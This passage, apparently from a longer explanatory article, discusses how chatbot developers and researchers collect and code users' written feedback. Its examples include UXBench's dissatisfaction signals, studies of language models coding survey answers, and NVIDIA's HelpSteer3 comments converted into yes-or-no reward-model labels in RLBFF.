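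Stray and colleagues screened the explanations for nonsense and off-topic answers, but they do not describe comparing the coding with human coding. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages, especially where two reasons are close.

The list also had no "other" option, so when an explanation fitted none of the 22 reasons, the model could only mark them all as false. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. The researchers also left out the 55% of responses with middling ratings, which may have drawn different complaints. Because the participants' own words still exist, someone can fill both gaps by coding them again.

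### Writing reasons for silent users

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had no such explanations for *UXBench*. The researchers, from Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, used conversation logs from a Chinese AI assistant with a dislike button. They found only 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions, so they also looked for behaviour that might indicate dissatisfaction.

| Signal | Times found in 40,000 sessions |
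|---|---|
| User repeated the request | 10,337 |
| User reworded the request | 4,773 |
| User replied too quickly to have read the response properly | 756 |
| User complained | 199 |
| User dismissed the response | 187 |
| User pressed dislike | 65 |

A program found the behavioural signals by looking for similar wording, typical complaint phrases and short reply times, and a language model checked the matches. Repeated and reworded requests outnumbered dislikes by more than 200 to one, but they are weaker evidence of disappointment. Someone might repeat a request for gift ideas because the first batch was good.

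The researchers then assembled 1,000 responses with negative signals and 1,000 with positive ones. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a reason for each in its own words. The researchers clustered these reasons and, after what the paper calls "human verification", arrived at ten types of failure. Each of the 1,000 negative cases was assigned one type.

| Failure type | Share of negative cases |
|---|---|
| Verbosity or redundancy | 34.3% |
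| Incomplete task | 24.8% |
| Misunderstood intent | 11.5% |
| Factual error | 11.0% |
| Unreliable information | 10.1% |
| Failure to follow instructions or format | 2.8% |
| Insufficiently informative | 2.2% |
| Unsuitable emotional tone | 2.0% |
| Safety or refusal problem | 0.9% |
| Technical error | 0.4% |

Verbosity was the most common complaint, though the PersTurnBench menu has no separate option for it. This ranking is plausible because responses with negative signals averaged 836 characters, compared with 748 for those with positive signals, even though the requests that prompted them were a third shorter. But a reader looking for a fault can call almost any long response verbose, just as the PersTurnBench evaluator could find missing detail in almost any plan. Each case also has only one label, so a long response that never finished the task could be counted under either of the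 two most common types.

In the human checks that Hong and colleagues describe in detail, three experts each read 50 responses, half with negative signals, and judged whether the user would be satisfied, but not why. They were right 66% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the failure types, Hong and colleagues don't report how many people verified them, how many cases they read or how often they agreed. Even a thorough check could establish that a response was too long, for example, but not that its length was what bothered the user.

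### Reasons for dissatisfaction the model would have missed

Hong and colleagues also tested whether models could classify, from a conversation, whether the user was satisfied with a response. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly classified 89.1% of the positive cases but only 61.5% of the negative ones. It therefore labelled about 385 of the 1,000 negative cases as satisfactory, although each has a failure type based on a reason the same model wrote.

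Knowing that a user was dissatisfied can help a reader find the cause. Someone who learns that the Lisbon plan got a low rating may look again and notice the missing prices. The model may also have been given the user's next message when it wrote the reasons, but the paper doesn't specify this. The failure rate on the recognition test therefore doesn't measure how many of the reasons are wrong. It does show that the model often misses what matters to users unless it is told that they were dissatisfied.

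Better models may not close the gap completely. The other general-purpose models recognised between 11.6% and 65.1% of negative cases. A model the researchers trained on users' explicit feedback reached 72.4%, close to the three experts' 72% to 76% on their smaller samples. Some reasons for users' dissatisfaction may not be visible in the conversation, such as a budget the user never mentioned.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that like and dislike signals don't explain why users are dissatisfied. They also argue that users press dislike immediately, without deliberating. If so, users asked for a reason might have to work one out afterwards, as a language model would. But users know what they wanted from the response and whether they read to the end.

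The failure types are therefore more useful as guesses to test than as a count of complaints. If verbosity causes a third of dissatisfaction, giving a random half of users shorter responses should noticeably reduce negative signals. Developers could also ask some users who press dislike why they did so. Dislikes are rare per session, but a large service still collects many. To train their model, Hong and colleagues used 8,559 negative cases with explicit feedback from May 2026. Asking for a reason in one in 20 of these cases would have meant about 430 requests.

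### How well models code open answers

Geer argued that closed questions dominated because open ones were difficult and expensive to code. Language models have greatly weakened that objection. The model made about 53,000 true-or-false decisions for the disliked political responses alone, which would take a person more than 70 hours at five seconds each. The remaining question is whether the model's labels are accurate enough to use.

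How accurately a language model sorts reasons depends heavily on the category. In *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues tested three models on 5,072 answers from people in Germany about why they took part in a survey panel. Two researchers had independently sorted the answers into 22 categories, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.91. The best model, GPT-4o, had an average F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match with the human coding.

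All three models scored around 0.9 on the three most common reasons: payment, interest and fun. Scores for the other specific reasons tended to fall as the reasons became rarer. The lowest scores, between 0.02 and 0.3, were for "no reason", "other" and "other survey characteristics", even though the human coders had used "no reason" and "other" more than any category except the top three. The models assigned far fewer answers to "other" than the human coders did.

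This weakness would matter for chatbot complaints, because a new kind of failure should first appear under "other". If a model puts complaints about invented hotel bookings under "insufficient detail", the developer loses the benefit of collecting free text, because nobody would have a reason to look for the evidence that is still in the original comments.

Training GPT-4o on 4,048 of the human-coded answers raised its average F1 to 0.87 on the remaining 1,024, mainly because it labeled the catch-all categories more accurately. But by then people had already coded most of the data. Running a model twice and comparing the labels would not have revealed its errors, because even the untrained models gave nearly the same labels both times.

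These models date from 2024, but results still differ between topics with newer ones. In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis*, Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 and human coders each create their own categories for 903 answers from European doctoral students. They measured how closely the model's groupings matched the human ones, on a scale where 0 is what random grouping would give and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement averaged 0.61 but ranged from 0.35 for ideas about improving students' finances to 0.85 for a final "anything else" question. Only one person coded the answers to each question, so the study can't show whether two people would have agreed any better.

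Long lists are difficult for people too. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), two researchers applied 38 labels to participants' open answers. Their agreement was low (average kappa 0.28), partly because many labels were rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average F1 of 0.53 on the same task. When people disagree this much, a model's low score could be due to the model or to the list of labels.

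Agreement with people may not be a good measure of how well a model codes. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five models apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant. When two people coded the same message, both chose, on average, 52% of the codes that at least one of them had chosen. For a person and a model, the figure was 30%. But when an education researcher compared human and model coding without knowing which was which, the researcher preferred the human coding in 51.5% of the cases with a clear preference.

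That near tie hides large differences between codes. Where only one side had used the code for teaching material adapted to different ability levels, the expert supported 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models' uses. For the code for questions that encourage deeper inquiry, the expert supported 23% of the human uses and 65% of the models' uses. Liu and colleagues found that models did worst where they had to infer an unstated teaching purpose. The results for single codes rest on few comparisons and one expert's opinion, but they suggest deciding separately for each reason whether a model may code it alone. A model could probably be left to code "the link is broken" sooner than "misunderstood what I wanted".

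### Checking a rare reason

A developer validating a model on a rare complaint will find few examples in a random sample. *The As-If Machine* (2026) checked a model against two people on 200 open answers. Among the 100 answers chosen at random, each person found only 9 to 13 positive cases, which left the agreement figures very uncertain. The researchers picked the other 100 partly by the model's labels, which they warn can make agreement look better than it is.

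For example, suppose 100 of 5,000 comments complain about an ignored budget. A model flags 60 comments, 50 of them correctly, and misses the other 50 complaints. A developer then checks all 60 flagged comments and 60 of the 4,940 that the model didn't flag. Only about 1% of the unflagged comments are missed complaints, so the 60 will probably contain one or none. From this check, the model seems to have found nearly every complaint, even though it found only half of them.

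Weighting the sample to match the full data corrects the bias, but an estimate based on one missed complaint is still very uncertain. It would help to check many more unflagged comments, especially those with words such as "price" or "euros", and to keep a random sample to find complaints without these words.

### Explanations that no coder can recover

Better coding doesn't help if the writer never gave a usable reason. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) showed people short exchanges in which a robot or chatbot replied to a user. Participants rated whether a machine could truthfully say the reply and whether they would be comfortable with it. They also rated the same reply as if a human had said it. For one randomly chosen exchange, they had to explain their ratings in about two to four sentences.

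The researchers read the 215 explanations that came with at least one rating of 3 or less out of 5 and sorted them into 20 categories. The largest category, with 80 explanations (37%), was "unclear", which included "It is very useful and also comfortable". The next largest, with 25, was for explanations that said machines can't have feelings or preferences.

These 80 had passed strict quality checks, in which the researchers kept only 47% of the completed surveys. They removed people who answered a repeated question inconsistently, failed a test question or wrote only a few words to explain low ratings. Gros and colleagues suggest that many of the paid participants may not have had well-thought-out reasons for their ratings. Some may have had a reason but expressed it badly. Even a more capable model could only guess from the text which was the case.

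Coders need a way to mark answers they can't classify, so that they don't have to guess. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), the models coding students' answers could use an "uncodable" category for entries such as "NA", and the researchers left blank answers out of the totals. Reporting the size of such a category makes the other percentages easier to interpret. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, for example, the explanation about feelings and preferences makes up 12% of all 215 explanations but 19% of the 135 clear ones.

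### Asking a follow-up question

An unclear explanation is easiest to fix while its writer can still answer questions. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues tested follow-up questions in a survey of about 1,800 Americans (*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, 2025). In one group, a chatbot replied to open answers with a single follow-up question, usually asking for more detail. On questions about the economy and the country's most important problem, coders who didn't know which group an answer came from found that this group's answers were more often specific and more often gave reasons.

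The follow-ups had modest drawbacks. The first one made people two to three percentage points more likely to abandon the survey, while later ones had no clear effect. Interviews took about six minutes instead of three, and those who finished rated the experience slightly worse. Almost all the first answers to these two questions were already relevant, and the chatbot asked nearly everyone to elaborate. The experiment therefore shows that follow-ups improve usable answers, but not how many of the 80 unclear explanations in *Robots-Dont-Cry* they would have made clear.

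In another group, the chatbot chose a category for each answer and asked the participant whether the category was right. Participants accepted 92% to 96% of its choices, depending on the question, but human coders who checked a sample agreed with only 61% to 91%. Participants chose "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders used it for 10% to 40% of answers. Barari and colleagues attribute the difference to people's tendency to say yes. A chatbot form that asks "Was the response too long?" after a vague comment would probably get too many yeses for the same reason. An open question such as "What would you have changed?" lets users name the problem themselves.

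In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people complete tasks with ChatGPT and with a version that included six aids for giving feedback. Participants gave better and more frequent feedback with the aids. The sample was small, and because the aids were tested together, the result doesn't show what a single follow-up question would achieve.

A form could limit the extra work by asking a follow-up question only when a model finds no reason it can categorize in the comment. It should store the first comment separately, since the follow-up question may partly shape the second. Users need to be able to answer "no particular reason". Otherwise, people who pressed dislike on impulse may invent a reason to get past the question.

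## Written feedback turned into yes-or-no labels for training

Developers can also use written reasons to train a reward model, which scores responses. A chatbot then learns to write responses that get high scores. Most reward models learn from comparisons in which a person marked one of two responses as better without giving a reason.

### What a preference leaves out

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a person asking two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, noted that political positions can change and suggested checking recent sources. The person preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. A reward model that favoured long, cautious answers would fit this comparison as well as one that favoured true answers.

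In the usual method, known as Bradley-Terry, the reward model gives each response a score, r. It predicts how likely a person is to prefer response A to response B from the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people made become more probable. In thousands of comparisons, some short, correct answers will beat long, wrong ones, so the model can learn to reward correctness. But if people tend to prefer longer answers, it will also learn to reward length.

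### The flags in InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a reward model of this kind. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to the same request, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. To evaluate the finished models, contractors also rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered 11 yes-or-no questions about it. Four questions covered whether the response followed the right instruction, met stated constraints, made things up or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. The other seven covered sexual content, violent content, encouragement of violence or self-harm, attacks on protected groups, harmful advice, opinions and moral judgements.

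The reward model learned only from the rankings. The flags showed where InstructGPT had improved on the earlier GPT-3 for the first four problems, but the other seven were too rare to reveal statistically significant differences.

A developer could train a model to predict such flags, but it would learn only about the faults on the list, and it would have few examples of the rare ones. For the Lisbon plan, a contractor could have recorded that the response broke a constraint, but not that the constraint was the budget. The list had no flag for a response that was too long or unclear.

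Annotators also lack the information to answer some yes-or-no questions. Ouyang and colleagues dropped an early question about whether a response was "potentially harmful" because contractors had to speculate about how someone would use the response. They replaced the question with narrower ones and suggested that future labellers could write critiques instead.

### The comments in HelpSteer3

The chip company NVIDIA later published critiques of 81,642 responses in *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind PersTurnBench). More than 7,000 paid annotators in over 80 countries took part. The requests came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and two other models answered each one. Annotators who judged science or programming responses needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree or work experience.

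Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, published the full guidelines, which asked annotators to:

- write two to ten sentences (50–250 words) about each response, without mentioning the other one
- begin by stating whether the response was not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful
- be specific, and avoid lists and phrases such as "I think that"
- check facts online if necessary, but not copy AI-generated text

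Annotators also rated each response on five scales, ticked any of 12 checkboxes that applied and stated which response they preferred. The guidelines included rules for overlapping faults. For example, giving a bulleted list when the user had asked for a table counted as a failure to follow instructions, not a formatting problem.

Three to five annotators commented on each response. The researchers kept the three comments whose helpfulness judgements agreed most, and removed cases where even those three differed widely. The remaining comments averaged 438 characters, or roughly 70 words. Agreement about which response was better looked very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, but it was measured after this filtering.

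These comments are third-party annotations, since the annotators had not written the requests. The ban on "I think that" probably also encouraged them to describe defects instead of their own reactions. Even so, they noticed different things in the same response. One request was only "Tourism marriage", and the response explained destination weddings. One annotator praised the response for making sense of an unclear request, another found some of its points generic and unnecessary, and the third called it perfectly helpful.

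### From a comment to a label

In September 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, turned these comments into yes-or-no labels. RLBFF stands for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback. Each label concerns a principle, meaning a standard that a response either meets or fails, such as "accuracy of information". The method has five steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek V3, reads a comment and lists the principles the annotator applied. For each one, it copies the supporting words and answers "yes", "no" or "partially". It sees only the comment, so it can't look for faults in the response itself.
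2. A program checks that the supporting words resemble a passage in the comment. This catches principles that the model made up.
3. The researchers remove "helpfulness", which every comment mentions in its first sentence, and every principle marked "partially".
4. Another program compares the meanings of the principles from different annotators. It keeps a principle only if both of the other annotators mentioned something similar.
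5. A reward model reads the conversation, the response and one principle, and learns to answer yes or no.

In one published example, a response fixed a user's code. An annotator called it mostly helpful because it solved the problem, included the full corrected code and followed the user's requirements. But the annotator also wanted inline comments, especially at line 5, where the fix had replaced "<=" with "<". DeepSeek turned this into the principle "includes inline comments", with the answer "no". If the other two annotators had mentioned something similar, the reward model would have learned to answer "no" when asked whether this response included inline comments. The label does not record which line needed a comment, or that the annotator was otherwise happy with the response.

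Most principles did not survive the filters.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Extraction | About 1.2 million principles, or roughly five per comment |
| Check of the supporting words | 2.2% removed |
| Removal of "helpfulness" | 4.5% removed |
| Removal of "partially" | 13.8% removed |
| Comparison across annotators | About 100,000 left, which combine into 33,000 labels |

The last filter removed about 90% of the principles that reached it. There were 33,000 labels for 81,642 responses, so at least 48,000 responses had no label. Wang and colleagues chose a strict filter because they had plenty of data and wanted to avoid training on one person's opinion or on extraction errors.

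But this filter discards the unusual complaints that make free text valuable. It would probably have removed the complaint about generic wedding advice, because only one of the three annotators made it. It can also remove a shared complaint if people describe it differently. If three annotators criticised the Lisbon plan for "missing prices", "ignoring the budget" and "being impractical", the program might not match these to a common principle. General terms are more likely to match, which may be why "clarity", "accuracy" and "relevance" were the most frequent words in the final labels. The labels still contained 1,414 different principles, far more than any fixed menu could offer.

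To check the extraction, three volunteers each read the same 126 comments, with one extracted principle per comment, and judged whether the principle and its answer were faithful to the comment. At least two of the three accepted 112 of the principles (88.9%). Agreement between the volunteers, measured by kappa, was only 0.447, although kappa can be low when most answers are the same, as they probably were here. The check covered only principles that DeepSeek had found, so it could not measure how many DeepSeek had missed. It also did not test whether the annotators were right about the responses.

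### Results on three benchmarks

Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the labels. The first is fast because it doesn't write out any reasoning. Its score depends on how confident it is that the response meets the principle:

score = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

A 50% probability of "yes" gives a score of 0, 90% gives 2.2, and 99% gives 4.6. The second kind, a generative reward model, writes out its reasoning before it answers. It takes more than ten seconds per task, while the fast model takes less than a tenth of a second.

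RM-Bench and JudgeBench test whether a reward model can identify the better of two responses, and mainly concern correctness. To test other qualities, Wang and colleagues created PrincipleBench from seven of the HelpSteer3 checkboxes, which NVIDIA had collected but not released. The seven covered incorrect information, missing information, missed requirements, repetition, irrelevance, awkward phrasing or formatting, and the wrong language. In each of PrincipleBench's 487 pairs, all three annotators agreed that one response met a principle and the other did not.

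| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, trained on yes-or-no labels | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Fast, trained on preferences | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| Generative, trained on yes-or-no labels | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Earlier NVIDIA generative model | 82.7% | 75.1% | 82.1% |

The fast model trained on yes-or-no labels beat the one trained on preferences on all three benchmarks. On PrincipleBench, however, it judged only about ten more of the 487 pairs correctly, even though only it was given the principle to judge. A response with one fault may often be worse overall, so a general preference is usually enough to choose correctly. A harder test would include pairs in which the response that meets the principle is worse in other ways.

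PrincipleBench is also not fully independent of the training data. Wang and colleagues used responses they had kept out of training, but annotators filled in the checkboxes and comments on the same form. Annotators who had just considered a box for repetition, for example, may have been more likely to mention repetition in their comments.

The generative model did best on the two correctness benchmarks, but on PrincipleBench it scored lower than the fast model trained on preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models give too much weight to correctness because their earlier training rewarded it.

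### Where the gains came from

The fairest comparison is between the two fast models, because both started from Llama 3.3 70B and were trained on similar requests and responses. Wang and colleagues also tested two versions in between.

| Training | Principle used in the test | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | None | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Yes-or-no labels for helpfulness only | Helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |
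| Yes-or-no labels for many principles | Accuracy of information | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Yes-or-no labels for many principles | Chosen for each type of task | 83.6% | 76.3% |

Replacing preferences with a single yes-or-no question added 1.4 points on RM-Bench and 2.5 on JudgeBench. Training on many principles added another 2.0 points on RM-Bench but none on JudgeBench. The biggest gain on JudgeBench, 5.4 of the 7.4 points, came from having someone choose a suitable principle for each type of task during the test. This was possible because the model had learned many principles from the written comments.

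That choice may also have given the model extra information. RM-Bench's safety questions include some requests that a model should refuse and some that it should answer. The researchers used "safety compliance" as the principle for the first kind and "compliance with prompt instructions" for the second, so the principle hints at whether a refusal is correct. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions they used "ethical compliance", an odd choice that they don't explain. Someone scoring new responses would have to choose principles without knowing which ones work best.

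The size of the base model mattered too. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, yes-or-no labels added only 1.1 points on each benchmark.

The effect of the feedback format is even harder to isolate for generative models, because the model trained on yes-or-no labels started from Qwen3-32B, while NVIDIA's earlier one started from a different model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, changing the base model but not the training data raised the JudgeBench score from 53.4% to 75.1%, a much larger difference than any in the RLBFF tests.

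The same problem affects the final experiment, in which Wang and colleagues used reward models to train a chatbot based on Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6 with the generative model trained on yes-or-no labels, and to 47.5 with the fast model trained on preferences. Only the generative model could reason before it answered, so the labels may explain only part of the difference.

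Loosening the filter for agreement between annotators increased the number of labels from 33,000 to 95,000 but lowered the reward model's JudgeBench score from 76.3% to 72.3%. Tightening the filter instead reduced the labels to 11,000 and the score to 73.7%. Some agreement between annotators therefore seems useful for training, although the same filter would be a poor way to discover new complaints.

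### What the conversion loses

A yes-or-no label can't record how well a response meets a principle. If the Lisbon plan had included the price of the hotel but not of the meals, an annotator might have called the costs partly covered, and the label would have been discarded. The score from NVIDIA's released reward model comes from the model's confidence in answering "yes", though NVIDIA describes the model as predicting "the extent" to which a response fulfils a principle. Confidence and extent differ because a model can be more confident that one plan contains a small factual error than that another contains a serious one.

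Extracting a principle from written feedback can also drop the conditions attached to it. An annotator may write that a response is too brief for a beginner, and the extracted principle may be only "level of detail". The reward model can recover some of the context from the conversation, but not if the annotator only assumed that the user was a beginner.

Separate labels also don't show what to do when principles conflict, or which of two faults is worse. In an example from the HelpSteer3 guidelines, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets these right but names England. Under the guidelines, the first response is better, although it contains more errors, because the user asked about the winner. Both responses would get a "no" for a principle such as "accuracy of facts".

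When Wang and colleagues trained the chatbot, the reward model scored its responses to each request against a single principle from the data. A principle's influence therefore depended partly on how often annotators had mentioned it, which isn't the same as how much it mattered to them. A preference records the overall judgement that separate labels leave out, so the two are useful together. NVIDIA has continued to use overall judgements. According to NVIDIA's *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), the reward model for its Nemotron 3 Super chatbot scores two responses for helpfulness and ranks them.

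### Coding the same text again

Wang and colleagues first used the HelpSteer3 comments to train one model that writes feedback and another that edits responses to address it. On the original Arena Hard benchmark, an editing model that received feedback scored 86.4, compared with 84.5 for one trained without it, although the margins of error overlapped. Although they had not collected the comments for this purpose, the researchers could convert them into yes-or-no labels six months later without more work from annotators.

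They also coded the short explanations that annotators gave for preferring one response to another. A program that searched for keywords such as "accurate", "missing" and "concise" linked 49.4% of the explanations to correctness, 49.5% to coherence and 31.2% to length or detail. In an earlier NVIDIA dataset, 67.7% mentioned correctness, but those explanations were more than twice as long because the guidelines had not limited them to one or two sentences. The higher percentage may therefore reflect longer explanations rather than greater concern for correctness.

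A developer could also use the original comments to recover some of the information lost in RLBFF, which would be impossible with the 33,000 labels alone. A second conversion could keep "partially" as an answer, record the conditions an annotator mentioned, or collect the complaints that only one annotator made.

Researchers in 2026 have been looking for ways to use more of what people write. A generative reward model writes a critique and then gives a verdict, but training usually checks only the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. For example, a model could prefer the answer about Ramaphosa because it is longer. The paper proposes using people's written critiques to train the model's critiques. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses human critiques to improve generative reward models. RLBFF also leaves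 the reasoning unchecked, because it rewards its generative model for the final yes or no, whatever reasons the model gives. The supporting words that DeepSeek copied from each comment could be used to check those reasons.

Other researchers write the criteria before anyone has commented. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes methods that turn a user's instructions into a checklist. Before the assistant plans the Lisbon trip, the checklist could include "costs no more than 600 euros". AdaPRA's own system judges the work of AI agents on long data science tasks, and can revise the criteria it receives. A checklist based on the request can catch a plan that exceeds the budget before the user complains, but it won't include wishes the user never stated, such as fewer museums.
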